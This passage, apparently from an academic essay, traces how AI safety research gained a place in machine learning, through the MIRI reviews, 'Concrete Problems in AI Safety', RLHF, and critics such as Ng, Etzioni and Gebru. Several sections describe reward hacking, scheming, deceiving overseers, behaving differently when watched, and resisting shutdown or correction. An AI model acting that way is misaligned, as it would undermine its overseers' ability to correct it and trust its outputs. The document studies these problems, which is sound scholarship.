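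The reviewers generally found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. Its advisers strongly agreed that the programme was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years.

Open Philanthropy published many of the reviews in full. In its *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), one professor complained that MIRI's procedure for estimating such probabilities takes double-exponential time. A procedure that takes 2^(2ⁿ) steps needs about 4 billion steps when n is 5 and 18 billion billion when n is 6. The professor also suspected that nobody could work out how close an early estimate was to the final one. He or she called the authors "smart guys" with "no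 real computer science sensibilities", but was enthusiastic about the general area and admitted reading their other papers carelessly.

One of the advisers preferred to study real systems, and gave double Q-learning as an example of good research. Q-learning, a popular method by which a program learns how valuable its options are, tends to overestimate their value. Researchers corrected this with double Q-learning, which also made the programs perform better.

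The reviewers were most impressed by a paper about a theorem-proving program that can reason about its own proofs. One reviewer estimated that only about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project. The paper had appeared at an established conference on theorem proving and contained almost nothing about AI safety.

MIRI (2016) described the reviews as "generally negative" and the criticisms as reasonable. Its executive director, Nate Soares, replied in more detail in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers* (2016). He explained that MIRI was not looking for practical procedures. The existing theories of ideal reasoning can't be computed at all, so MIRI considered even a hopelessly slow procedure progress. He agreed that neither of the two papers on logical uncertainty was compelling on its own, but said that together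 they had led to logical induction, which he thought much more interesting.

Soares had also predicted the reviews. For one of these papers, he gave a 60 per cent chance that an outside reviewer's verdict would be "meh" and 20 per cent each for good and bad. Yudkowsky had written beforehand that the techniques that eventually mattered would probably have very simple cores, and that a reviewer who had not struggled with the problem would think, "Oh I could have thought of that".

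MIRI expected lukewarm reviews whether or not it had made progress, so the reviews are weak evidence about its progress and much better evidence of how academics received the work. This also left outsiders with hardly any way to find out whether MIRI was right. The outside professors, who had no part in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", were mostly unimpressed. So were the four advisers, though they may have been biased, because they had just helped to write that paper, which proposed a rival approach. Paul Christiano, the adviser who had thought about these questions the longest, tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI.

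Open Philanthropy had considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years but gave it $500,000 for one year. It thought its own judgement might be wrong, and it wanted to recognise that MIRI had been writing about the alignment problem since 2001, when hardly anyone else was. It also worried that MIRI's "idiosyncratic and undiplomatic" communication had often made mainstream researchers dismissive, or afraid that colleagues would associate them with MIRI.

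Open Philanthropy increased its funding for MIRI anyway. Open Philanthropy (2017) recommended another $3.75 million over three years, and in February 2019 it added $2,652,500 over two (*Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support*, 2019). In late 2018, MIRI announced that it would keep most of its new results private by default, partly because they might help others build more powerful AI. This policy was consistent with the belief that such AI could kill everyone. But academics can't cite, teach or correct work they can't read, so MIRI had largely given up on persuading them with its new research.

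### Five problems for a cleaning robot

In the summer of 2016 Ariel Conn of the Future of Life Institute watched four White House symposia on AI. Conn (2016), in *Transcript*, recalls how often researchers insisted that the talks should be only about short-term issues. That June, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, had given such researchers a way to work on safety without discussing anything else. The six authors worked at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. They wrote about accidents, by which they meant harmful behaviour that nobody intended and that comes from poor design. They illustrated five problems with an imaginary robot that cleans an office:

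- Side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because that is the quickest way across the room.
- Reward hacking: it earns points when it sees no mess, so it switches off its camera.
- Scalable oversight: it should throw away sweet wrappers and keep lost phones, but it can't ask people about every object.
- Safe exploration: it tries out new ways of mopping and puts a wet mop in an electrical socket.
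- Distributional shift: it learned to clean in offices, and its habits are dangerous in a factory.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" reviewed earlier work on each problem and suggested experiments. To study side effects, for example, a researcher could have a simulated robot push a block through a room full of vases, rearrange the vases each time, and check whether the robot learns to avoid them without being told to.

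Side effects are hard to penalize correctly. If the robot loses points for any change in the room, it will also try to stop other people from changing things. Another option is to penalize the robot for having influence, but the usual measure counts a button that can cut off electricity to a million houses as only one bit, because there are only two options. A robot penalized for influence might even smash a vase to remove the option of smashing it later. A graduate student could test a better measure in simulation and publish the result.

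Amodei and his co-authors mention superintelligence as one of the "extreme scenarios" that had dominated public discussion. They think people can discuss accidents productively without such scenarios, which can lead to needless speculation. They describe MIRI's work as more philosophical than their own and little concerned with modern machine learning. Olah (2016) introduced the paper on Google's research site in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, and likewise argued that safety concerns needed a basis in real machine-learning research.

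Amodei and his co-authors knew the original argument well. A Future of Life Institute grant supported Christiano's work on the paper, and they thank Karnofsky, Dewey and Nick Beckstead in the acknowledgements. Parts of the argument remain in the paper. They warn that if a person supplies a machine's reward, the machine may have an incentive to coerce or harm that person. They call shutdown "an interesting problem in its own right" and say that the risk of larger accidents is hard to gauge. But they don't argue that AI could cause human extinction. The 2015 list of research priorities had included more about very capable machines.

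### From paperclips to reward hacking

Reward hacking is the clearest example of how the argument changed when machine-learning researchers took it up. Burden retells a version of Bostrom's story in which people ask a superintelligence for exactly one million paperclips and tell it to shut down afterwards. The machine can never be certain that it has counted correctly. Each recount makes a mistake slightly less likely, so it has an incentive to turn the planet into a machine for counting paperclips. Bostrom calls this "perverse instantiation" because the result meets the goal as stated but violates its purpose.

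In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions and learns to choose those that earn the most reward. The true reward, R(a), measures how good action a really is for the people who built the program. They usually can't write this down, so they pay the program a proxy reward, P(a), which is something they can measure. If a\* is the available action with the highest true reward, and â is the one with the highest proxy reward, the loss from optimising the proxy is

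L = R(a\*) − R(â).

The loss is zero if the proxy leads to an action as good as the best one, and otherwise it is positive.

Amodei and colleagues give the example of a designer who notices that an office gets cleaner when a cleaning robot uses more bleach, and so rewards the robot for using bleach. Suppose each litre adds 10 points of cleanliness, but x litres also do x² points of damage through fumes and stains. The true reward is then R(x) = 10x − x², which is highest at 5 litres. The proxy reward, P(x) = 10x, keeps rising with x, so a robot that maximizes it always uses all the bleach it can get.

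| Bleach available (litres) | Proxy reward | True reward | Best possible true reward | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 16 | 16 | 0 |
| 5 | 50 | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| 8 | 80 | 16 | 25 | 9 |
| 12 | 120 | −24 | 25 | 49 |

A designer who tested the robot with 2 litres would find nothing wrong, but with 12 litres the same robot with the same goal leaves the office worse than if it had done nothing. Economists call this Goodhart's law: a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. As in the paperclip story, the flaw in the goal does more harm as the machine becomes more capable.

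Soares and his co-authors even use the same real example as Amodei and his. In 2002 two researchers used a program that imitates evolution to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. One design instead worked as a radio and picked up signals from nearby computers. Soares and his co-authors conclude that generally intelligent machines would be far better at finding such solutions. Amodei and his co-authors cite the case as one of several signs that reward hacking is a general problem, worth studying with current methods.

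*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) describes another case, in which a program playing a boat-racing game got a high score without finishing the race. Its boat went the wrong way, caught fire and crashed into other boats.

But the paperclip machine also stops people from correcting it, which makes the disaster permanent. The cleaning robot's owner can smell the bleach, unplug the robot and change the reward. So a researcher who works on reward hacking has to accept that goals are hard to specify, but not that a machine would resist correction.

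### Learning from human preferences

If designers can't write down the true reward, a program might learn it from people. Christiano, Leike and colleagues made this practical for modern systems in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). They worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, and two of them, Christiano and Dario Amodei, had also co-written "Concrete Problems".

Their program plays a video game or moves a simulated robot. A person watches two clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one. A neural network, the reward model, learns to predict these choices by giving each clip a score. If the scores are r₁ and r₂, the model predicts that the person will choose the first clip with probability

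e^(r₁) / (e^(r₁) + e^(r₂)).

If two clips score 2 and 1, for example, the model predicts a 73 per cent chance that the person will prefer the first. When the person's choices differ from the predictions, training changes the scores. Meanwhile, the program practises to raise its predicted score, and the person compares new clips.

People with no technical expertise could make the comparisons, and each one took them three to five seconds. With between 30 minutes and five hours of their time, the program learned most of the games and robot tasks without access to the real score. It learned to do a backflip, a task whose reward is hard to write by hand, from about an hour of feedback. People had to judge less than 1 per cent of what the program did.

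Christiano and his co-authors present this work mainly as a way to make reinforcement learning useful for tasks with vague goals, such as scrambling an egg. One sentence of the introduction cites Bostrom, Russell and "Concrete Problems" on the worry that a system's objectives may not match our values, but readers can use the method without considering that worry.

The reward model is a proxy, so a program can hack it too. Christiano and his co-authors found that the program was less able to exploit the model's weaknesses if people kept comparing clips throughout training. The next year, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) added examples of people playing. The program played two of nine games better than any human without seeing the score, but the paper still reported some reward hacking.

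OpenAI later used the method on language models. For InstructGPT, which it introduced in early 2022, people compared written answers instead of video clips. They preferred answers from a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. OpenAI trained ChatGPT in a similar way and released it that November. Other companies adopted the method for their chatbots.

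This is probably the best evidence in AI for Fujimura's idea that researchers adopt work they can do with the tools they have. Companies wanted models that followed instructions, and this method produced them, whatever the engineers thought about extinction. Companies could measure whether customers preferred the new model, so better wording can't explain the method's adoption. Still, some of the people who developed it cared about long-term risk, so the original argument may have helped start work that later spread without it.

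The method works only when a person can recognise good behaviour, which is a serious limit for someone who worries about superintelligence. If a machine's work is too complicated to judge, training may reward work that only looks good. Hendrycks and colleagues warned in 2021 that advanced systems might learn to deceive people simply because deception wins more approval.

### Tests, a longer list and workshops

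Researchers also needed standard tests. DeepMind's *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) pointed out that shared collections of images and games had often sped up machine-learning research, and that safety had no comprehensive equivalent. It offered a set of small simulated environments where groups using different methods could compare their results.

By 2021 language models had created new problems, and Hendrycks and his co-authors, two of whom had also co-written "Concrete Problems" (2016), drew up a longer list. Its four parts are robustness to rare events and attacks, monitoring, alignment, and "systemic safety", which includes using machine learning to defend computers against hackers. They define the field as research to make the adoption of machine learning more beneficial, "with emphasis on long-term and long-tail risks". *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) notes that this definition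 of safety is broader than the one in "Concrete Problems".

They also gave a reason to hurry that did not depend on superintelligence. They cited a report for the US Department of Defense which found that engineers make about 75 per cent of the most critical safety decisions early in development.

But they also return to parts of the old argument. They suggest research on systems that develop unintended goals, such as self-preservation and seeking power, and discuss systems that might learn to behave differently when watched. In one experiment, simulated organisms evolved to "play dead" during tests and behave differently afterwards. Volkswagen sold cars designed to evade emissions monitoring.

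Researchers discussed these problems at workshops held at the main machine-learning conferences. Steinhardt's 2016 workshop was called "Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild", a title that did not suggest science fiction. A workshop on safe machine learning followed at another leading conference in 2019, and the 2022 NeurIPS conference had an "ML Safety Workshop". Students could present unfinished work at these workshops and meet future supervisors. Frickel and Gross think this kind of repeated contact helps a movement grow. The workshops are weaker evidence that the whole field accepted AI safety, because the big conferences host dozens of workshops every year on all kinds of subjects.

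### Did this dilute the subject or secure it?

Course notes from Simon Fraser University in Canada give some support to the view that the new framing diluted AI safety. *Concrete AI Safety Problems* begins with the paperclip machine and says that to many people such ideas seem "more science-fiction than science". It then turns to the 2016 paper for the "real safety problems" of existing systems. Students learn about reward hacking, but they may also learn that the argument behind much of the early interest in it is far-fetched.

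Researchers prefer problems they can test, and in 2016 nobody could test a machine clever enough to fake good behaviour until it had enough power to stop pretending. None of the five problems in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" is mainly about such a machine. Amodei and his co-authors did suggest a "trip wire", a deliberate loophole that would reveal a program willing to cheat, and they admitted that a capable program might recognise the trap and avoid it. They gave that possibility one sentence, although MIRI considered it close to the centre of the problem. As the list of safety problems grew broader, it also became easier to relabel ordinary work, such as image recognition, as safety research.

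The 2016 reviews suggest that few machine-learning researchers would have taken an interest without the new framing, since capable computer scientists had read MIRI's papers closely and mostly did not see why they should care. The practical agenda attracted people who could run experiments, and some of these researchers had years of experience with reward models by the time language models raised questions about honesty and deception. Their bet on deep learning also turned out well, since deep learning produced today's most capable systems.

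Many people who worry about existential risk now seem to agree that their movement relied too much on theory, was too insular and put people off with extreme views. These were among the mistakes mentioned most often in *Big Picture AI Safety*, which reports interviews with 17 AI safety researchers in 2023 and early 2024. But nobody from MIRI was available for an interview, so the people most likely to defend theory are missing. Some interviewees also thought supporting the leading AI companies had been a mistake, which is a fair worry about a method that made those companies' products so much better.

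The new framing secured the research problems a place in machine learning. Critics are right that it diluted the argument, because someone could read all these papers and still not know why anybody expects AI to cause human extinction. Whether that matters for safety depends on how much researchers can learn about systems that might resist correction by studying systems they can still correct. Improvements in chatbots can't settle this question, because people can still judge most of what a chatbot writes.

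Members of the field proposed the practical problems themselves, so these problems hardly needed the first two steps on the scale of uptake. They were at the third step by 2017, when researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind and Berkeley were publishing on them, and they reached the fourth through courses like Simon Fraser's and the center at Berkeley. MIRI's mathematics reached the second step, mostly because a funder paid for the replies, and only the shutdown problem clearly reached the third. These papers cite Bostrom but barely discuss the argument for existential risk. Machine-learning researchers who thought the argument was wrong mostly said so elsewhere.

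## Who objected to AI safety's place in academia, and how were they answered?

AI researchers who thought existential risk was a silly worry mostly said so in interviews and magazines. Ethicists and social scientists joined them from about 2016. Philosophers had attacked particular premises of the existential risk argument, but many of these critics asked whether anybody should spend time and money on the subject at all.

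### Overpopulation on Mars

In February 2015, a journalist asked Andrew Ng, a member of the 2009 panel who then worked at the Chinese search company Baidu, about the warnings from Musk and Hawking. In the interview, which a later site reprints as Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, Ng said he didn't work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason that he didn't work on "combating overpopulation on the planet Mars".

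Ng thought dangerous AI might be hundreds or thousands of years away, and he couldn't see a productive way to work on it yet. He pointed out that machine translation programs had processed far more Chinese and English text than a person could read in a lifetime, but still translated much worse than people. He concluded that human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms.

Stuart Russell answered him in 2019 in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*. Russell argued that when to start on a problem depends on how long the solution will take as well as on when the problem will arrive. If astronomers found a large asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to act. He also thought the comparison with Mars was false, because nobody was trying to move billions of people there, while companies and governments were putting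 huge resources into more capable AI. He compared AI development instead to a plan to move the human race to Mars with no thought for what people would breathe.

The asteroid analogy addresses the distance but not Ng's other point, which amounted to saying that the problem wasn't doable, in Fujimura's sense. Engineers can calculate an asteroid's path, whereas nobody in 2015 knew how the first very capable AI would work. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" answered this objection better than any analogy. Ng's example also soon became outdated, since language models now translate well.

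Other sceptics doubted the danger itself. Yann LeCun often said that machines would have no instinct for self-preservation unless people built one in. Russell replied with Omohundro's argument that almost any goal gives a machine a reason to stay switched on. A report from Stanford's century-long study of AI, which grew out of the 2009 panel, went further and described superhuman robots as probably impossible. Russell found this odd from a field that had always hoped to build very intelligent machines, and he suspected "tribalism", a wish to defend AI against what looked like an attack. He may be right, but he was guessing at motives, and he objected when his opponents did the same.

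### What Etzioni asked the AAAI fellows

In March 2016 AAAI sent an anonymous survey to 193 of its fellows, who are elected for long and significant contributions to AI, on behalf of Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI. Its only question was when we would achieve superintelligence, defined in Bostrom's words as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* reports that 80 fellows (41 per cent) replied.

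| Answer | Share of replies | Number of fellows |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni published the results that September in *MIT Technology Review* and presented them as evidence that few experts saw AI as a threat to humanity. He reasoned that anything more than 25 years away was "beyond the foreseeable horizon".

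Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe replied in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that the survey had asked about dates and had not mentioned danger. Russell himself had ticked "more than 25 years", so Etzioni had counted one of the best-known people warning about AI as unworried. Bostrom's case didn't depend on an early date either, and he thought that surveys of researchers gave too little weight to late dates. Russell and Dafoe wrote that, by Etzioni's logic, we should also ignore catastrophic climate change.

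Dafoe and Russell are clearly right about what the poll measured, but the Bostrom survey they offer instead is less convincing. More than half of the researchers who answered that survey gave at least a 15 per cent chance that human-level AI would turn out "on balance bad" or "extremely bad". Because this figure combines those who feared a catastrophe with those who feared only more harm than good, it doesn't show how many were worried about extinction. Etzioni's poll is still awkward for AI safety, since a quarter of the eminent researchers who answered it rejected the first step of the argument outright.

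Etzioni apologised that his article had quoted an anonymous AAAI fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump. He still maintained that scientists should judge claims about AI risk by data.

### Does fear of extinction crowd out present harms?

Many critics thought the subject did damage even if its researchers were sincere. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, trace this worry to a 2016 *Nature* article in which Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo warned that misguided fears of AI would divert resources. Ng soon made a similar argument, that hype about evil robots was hiding a more serious problem, the loss of jobs (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2017).

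The dispute intensified in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. In March the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause training the most powerful systems for at least six months, and more than 30,000 people signed it. In May leading AI scientists and company heads signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *Big bang, low bar*, a later reply to the editors of *Nature*, recounts that in June they told people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday". In *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and Lajoie warned that a focus on extinction might prevent people from dealing with the harm AI was already doing. Richards and Lajoie are academics who work on AI, and Agüera y Arcas is a vice president at Google, so the objection did not come only from AI ethicists.

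Warnings about existential risk could in principle distract from AI's present harms, because newspaper readers, donors and legislators have limited attention. But a person who starts to worry about one danger of a technology may also become more alert to the others. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested which of these happens to the public. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, and registered their hypotheses in advance. Some participants read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about present harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated what AI could do, how likely various outcomes were or how serious they would be.

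The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about it. In the first experiment, they raised ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale, but they also raised ratings of its capacity to cause immediate harm by 0.18 points. In the second experiment, the same kind of headline lowered ratings of the severity of present harms by 0.42 points out of ten, which gave the critics some support. That result was borderline after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests, and it did not recur in the third and largest experiment. In that experiment, every group, including people who had just read about extinction, thought AI more likely to cause immediate harm than a catastrophe.

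Hoes announced the finding on social media by contrasting current threats with "sci-fi doom". *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a LessWrong post, calls the phrase totally inappropriate. But the phrase makes the result more credible, since Hoes was evidently not trying to help people who worry about extinction.

However, five headlines can't show how years of news coverage affect people, and people can rate two problems highly without having to choose between them, as a government department or foundation must when it allocates its budget. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, makes the same distinction. It treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

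There is less evidence about money. In November 2023, at the height of the dispute, ten American foundations announced plans to give more than $200 million to work on AI's effects on the public. They might have given more if nobody had raised the risk of extinction. But most of the donors who funded AI safety became interested in AI because of existential risk, so their money probably would not otherwise have gone to research on biased algorithms.

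The evidence from laws is mixed. Constantin (2026) notes in *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction* that the European Union's AI Act covers both kinds of danger. One paragraph of the Act lists disinformation and major accidents alongside loss of control and models that copy themselves. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 also covered both, but less evenly. Ahmed (2023) points out in *From Algorithmic Monoculture to Epistemic Monoculture* that the order used the Defense Production Act, a law with real force, for the most powerful models. For known social harms, it called for "standards" and "guidelines" that might be hard to enforce. This difference in treatment is better evidence for the critics than anything in the surveys, although one order can't show that the fear of extinction caused it.

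Some critics think companies encourage the fear. Ng told a US Senate forum in December 2023 that large companies were hyping it to get rules that would "pull up the ladder" against new competitors. He put the chance of extinction at about one in 10 million over a century. In September 2026 he told Bloomberg TV that companies were doing it again. Transformer describes a subtler tactic: a company warns that powerful AI could be catastrophic, then presents itself as the responsible developer that has to build it first.

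*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) goes through this objection premise by premise. It explains the growth of investment in AI more simply: ChatGPT impressed investors and frightened other people at the same time. But it accepts that executives who resist regulation and offer to regulate themselves could well distract from present harms. A company can also profit from a true warning, so its motives don't settle whether the danger is real. The warnings that annoyed Ng in 2026 began when a researcher resigned from Anthropic and accused his former employers of gambling with people's lives, which would be an unlikely form of advertising for the company. Constantin reports that her publication looked into the posts that followed and found people imitating one another rather than a coordinated campaign.

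Marcus (2026) still raises this objection in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, arguing that constant talk of the end of the world has made AI's real harms worse. AlgorithmWatch, which campaigns on the social effects of algorithms, wants governments to consider long-term risks, but thinks superintelligence gets too much attention when existing models already need regulation.

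### Transhumanists and eugenicists

Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres objected to the origins of AI safety's ideas. In a 2024 paper they grouped seven movements under the name "the TESCREAL bundle": transhumanism, Extropianism (an early form of transhumanism), singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism (the LessWrong kind), effective altruism and longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the far future. Gebru and Torres trace much of AI safety to eugenics, the attempt to improve humanity by controlling who has children. They point to links between the movements' thinkers and organisations, and to a shared idea of intelligence that resembles IQ. They also find a pattern familiar from religion, in which the same technology could bring paradise or an apocalypse. Silva and Oduro (2026) summarise the argument and build on it in *Whose Safety*.

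Some of the links are real. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in the 1950s, was later president of Britain's Eugenics Society. Bostrom was a transhumanist, and his institute's first major project was about human enhancement. A racist email he wrote in 1996 made the charge easier to believe.

According to *Don’t slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023), people in AI safety reply that the label lumps together largely unrelated ideas. It covers both people who want to build superintelligence as soon as possible and people who want to ban it. A bad origin also doesn't make a claim false. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also developed correlation and regression, which researchers now use to detect discrimination.

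The objection is stronger when it explains what a field overlooks. *Insidious Imaginaries* (Grba, 2025) gives an example from Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risks, which counts a permanent failure to reach advanced technology as an existential catastrophe. A fair and sustainable society that stopped inventing things would belong in the same category as a nuclear holocaust. Only someone who already hopes for a transhuman future is likely to accept that. But a researcher can drop this part of the definition and still want to prevent extinction, which almost everyone considers bad.

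Silva and Oduro examined whether AI safety research overlooks race. They used a language model to sort the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. Of the 2,182 papers it classified as AI safety, eight mentioned race, and none named Black communities. They also examined AI companies' policies on what would make them stop or add safeguards. Most didn't include racial discrimination as a trigger, though NVIDIA's and Cohere's policies covered discrimination.

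Their method partly creates the separation they report, because the model had to put each paper in one category, and the instructions gave discrimination as an example of AI ethics and loss of control as an example of AI safety. A paper on racist chatbots would therefore normally count as ethics, whoever wrote it. Still, a safety paper could have mentioned race in passing, and hardly any did. That is good evidence of a narrow range of concerns, but it doesn't show that eugenics is the cause, since most technical papers on machine learning don't mention race either.

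### A closed community

In spring 2022 Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues at Princeton University began to study how people in AI safety produce and spread knowledge, which they call the field's epistemic culture. They read the founding texts on existential risk, identified which research, fellowships and organisations donors were funding, and described what that funding had produced. The result was *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*.

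They identified four places where the community forms its ideas. The first is online, where people argue on forums such as LessWrong and the charity 80,000 Hours gives career advice. The second is forecasting, where people predict when AI will pass particular tests. Some in the field treat a model that beats the forecast as a reason to spend more on safety. The third is research papers on alignment, robustness and related problems. The fourth is prize competitions, which reward more of this work with up to $1 million shared among the winners. Organisers hold some of these competitions at academic computer science conferences.

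These activities reinforce one another. A student might read *Superintelligence*, discuss it on a forum, get career advice there and end up working on alignment at OpenAI. Ahmed notes that more and more people enter the field without believing in effective altruism or longtermism, but they still have to pass through institutions that believers set up. Ahmed fears an "epistemic monoculture" in which one way of thinking about safety displaces the others.

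The study describes well how the community works, but it can't show that AI safety is more closed than other fields, because Ahmed and her colleagues didn't examine any others in the same way. Most academic fields have a few dominant funders and many people who know each other. Ahmed and her colleagues also started with what donors had paid for, which made them more likely to find people whom those donors connected.

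A reader who commented on Ahmed's article expected the problem to solve itself because computer security experts and politicians were becoming interested and would soon outnumber the field's longtime members. People in the field more often defend their publishing habits as a way to save time. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, a non-profit that tests AI models, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which he likened to three years elsewhere. Peer review in computer science has also become unreliable, and some overworked reviewers give the papers to ChatGPT.

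Speed is a good reason to post results early, but it doesn't explain why so few outsiders see them. David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, asked safety researchers outside academia why they avoided machine-learning conferences. They said that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they didn't know how to write such papers, and that they were too busy. This isolation has led researchers who study language processing to complain that newcomers to interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network, keep reinventing existing methods. Transformer, which discloses that Coefficient Giving is its main funder, reports all this sympathetically, so even people who depend on the field's donors now make this criticism in public.

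### Signing apes and scheming machines

In 2025 a group of researchers questioned the evidence for scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues goals its developers didn't intend. They compared research on scheming with research from fifty years earlier, when psychologists taught chimpanzees signs and reported that the animals were using language. One of the psychologists, Herbert Terrace, at first believed that his chimpanzee, Nim, was making sentences. After studying the videotapes, he concluded that Nim was mostly copying signs the teachers had just made.

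The 2025 critics thought that AI safety researchers could fool themselves in a similar way. In a passage that Transformer quotes, they say that most of these researchers are sincerely worried about powerful AI and so may "over-interpret in favour of 'rogue' AI behaviours". A small, close community of overlapping authors had written most of the papers. Members of such a group have little reason to look for a mundane explanation, such as that a model is playing a role the experimenters' instructions suggested.

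The critics wanted better evidence because they took the risk seriously, as the journalist Sigal Samuel wrote in *Vox*. AI researchers can supply that evidence more easily than Terrace's colleagues could. There was only one Nim, the chimpanzee Terrace studied, but anyone with access to a model can run the same test a thousand times, change one sentence of the instructions and see whether the behaviour disappears. A separate team can do the same if the developer lets it use the model.

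There is also the practical reply that a model that deceives people only because it is imitating a fictional character still deceives them, and could do real damage if it had access to a bank account. The reason for the deception matters more for predicting when it will happen again. Bias can also run in the other direction. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that the company had a much lower bar for claims about how good AI would be than for claims about its dangers.

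### Boundary work by both camps

Ng was doing boundary work when he called warnings of extinction science fiction, but he doesn't seem to have wanted to keep anyone out of academia, at least at first. He said in 2016 that he didn't object to other people setting up committees on killer robots but didn't want to be on one (Fortune, 2016).

Others were less tolerant. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* quotes someone on the alignment side who recalls that anyone who raised the subject would be "treated like a crazy person" and might damage their job prospects. This resembles what Gieryn described among the Edinburgh anatomists, although one person's recollection doesn't show how often it happened. Naomi Saphra, who works on interpretability at Harvard, compared academics' old suspicion of the field to how you feel about "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion".

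People in AI safety also drew boundaries. Some dismissed research on bias as dumb, or as an argument about status. The field also controlled access to some of its own venues, such as the AI Alignment Forum, a more selective offshoot of LessWrong. New members must earn "significant trust" from existing ones, and the moderators say that doing alignment research for a living isn't enough. A professor with a long record in the subject might therefore have to post on LessWrong before joining the discussion.

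AI ethicists often suffered more serious consequences, but usually from companies. Silva and Oduro write that Google fired Gebru over a paper on the risks of large language models, while Google said that she had resigned. According to *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI*, companies that had fired people for raising ethical concerns often later invested heavily in alignment. Ethicists understandably resented this, although most alignment researchers had no part in the firings.

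The usual terms also contribute to the dispute. "Near-term" suggests that people who study discrimination are short-sighted, although discrimination will be around for a long time. If "safety" refers only to preventing extinction, it leaves out harms such as a person being sent to prison because of a biased program.

### Four ways to handle the split

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, describe four ways in which researchers handle the split between AI ethics and AI safety:

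- **Radical confrontation:** they try to discredit the other side.
- **Disengagement:** they refuse to discuss the disagreement, often by saying that they want to get on with technical work.
- **Compartmentalised coexistence:** they share conferences and committees but keep to separate agendas.
- **Critical bridging:** they set out where they disagree and look for problems they can work on together.

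They think confrontation can be useful when it reveals who gets to decide what counts as "real" safety or "serious" ethics. But it more often turns into personal attacks and drives newcomers away. At the White House symposia of 2016, researchers insisted on discussing only short-term issues, which looks like disengagement.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh propose these four patterns but don't count how many researchers follow each one. They did collect data on whether the two fields have enough in common for bridging to work. They gathered the titles and abstracts of 1,770 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences and 1,780 papers on AI safety. Because AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, they took most of the safety papers from the websites of laboratories and researchers. One of them then went through the papers in random order, seeing only the titles and abstracts, and assigned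 each paper up to three risks and up to three remedies from a list.

They found several shared problems. Researchers in both fields worry that nobody can explain an AI system's decisions. An ethicist may want an explanation that a rejected loan applicant can use to appeal, while a safety researcher wants to look inside the model to understand and control it. Both distrust the benchmarks that companies use to advertise their models, and both study what happens when a system is given data unlike its training data. The ethicist may worry that the system will become unfair, and the safety researcher that it will become unreliable.

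The comparison relies on one person's judgement for the categories of all 3,550 papers, and its safety group leaves out blog posts, where that field does much of its arguing. The two sides also chose their venues differently, so some of the differences may come from the venues. But the overlaps are probably real, because they appeared despite the different choice of venues.

Working together is harder than finding a shared topic. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* mentions alignment researchers who went to ethics conferences and asked people directly why they dismissed the risk of rogue machines. Such directness was normal in their own community, but the ethicists felt interrogated. Both groups could improve the same benchmark without discussing that risk, but they would have to discuss it before they could agree on how to divide a budget. The division depends on how likely AI is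 to escape human control, which is probably what they disagree about most.

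## How far is AI safety accepted today, and what brought that about?

While ethicists and safety researchers argued over attention and money, AI safety became an ordinary subject at the conferences that matter most for machine-learning careers. Silva and Oduro searched the papers of ten conferences for mentions of race and also counted how many papers were about safety.

| Year | Papers accepted | Safety papers | Share |
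|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 6,946 | 34 | 0.5% |
| 2023 | 10,736 | 160 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 14,513 | 580 | 4.0% |
| 2025 | 20,160 | 1,282 | 6.4% |

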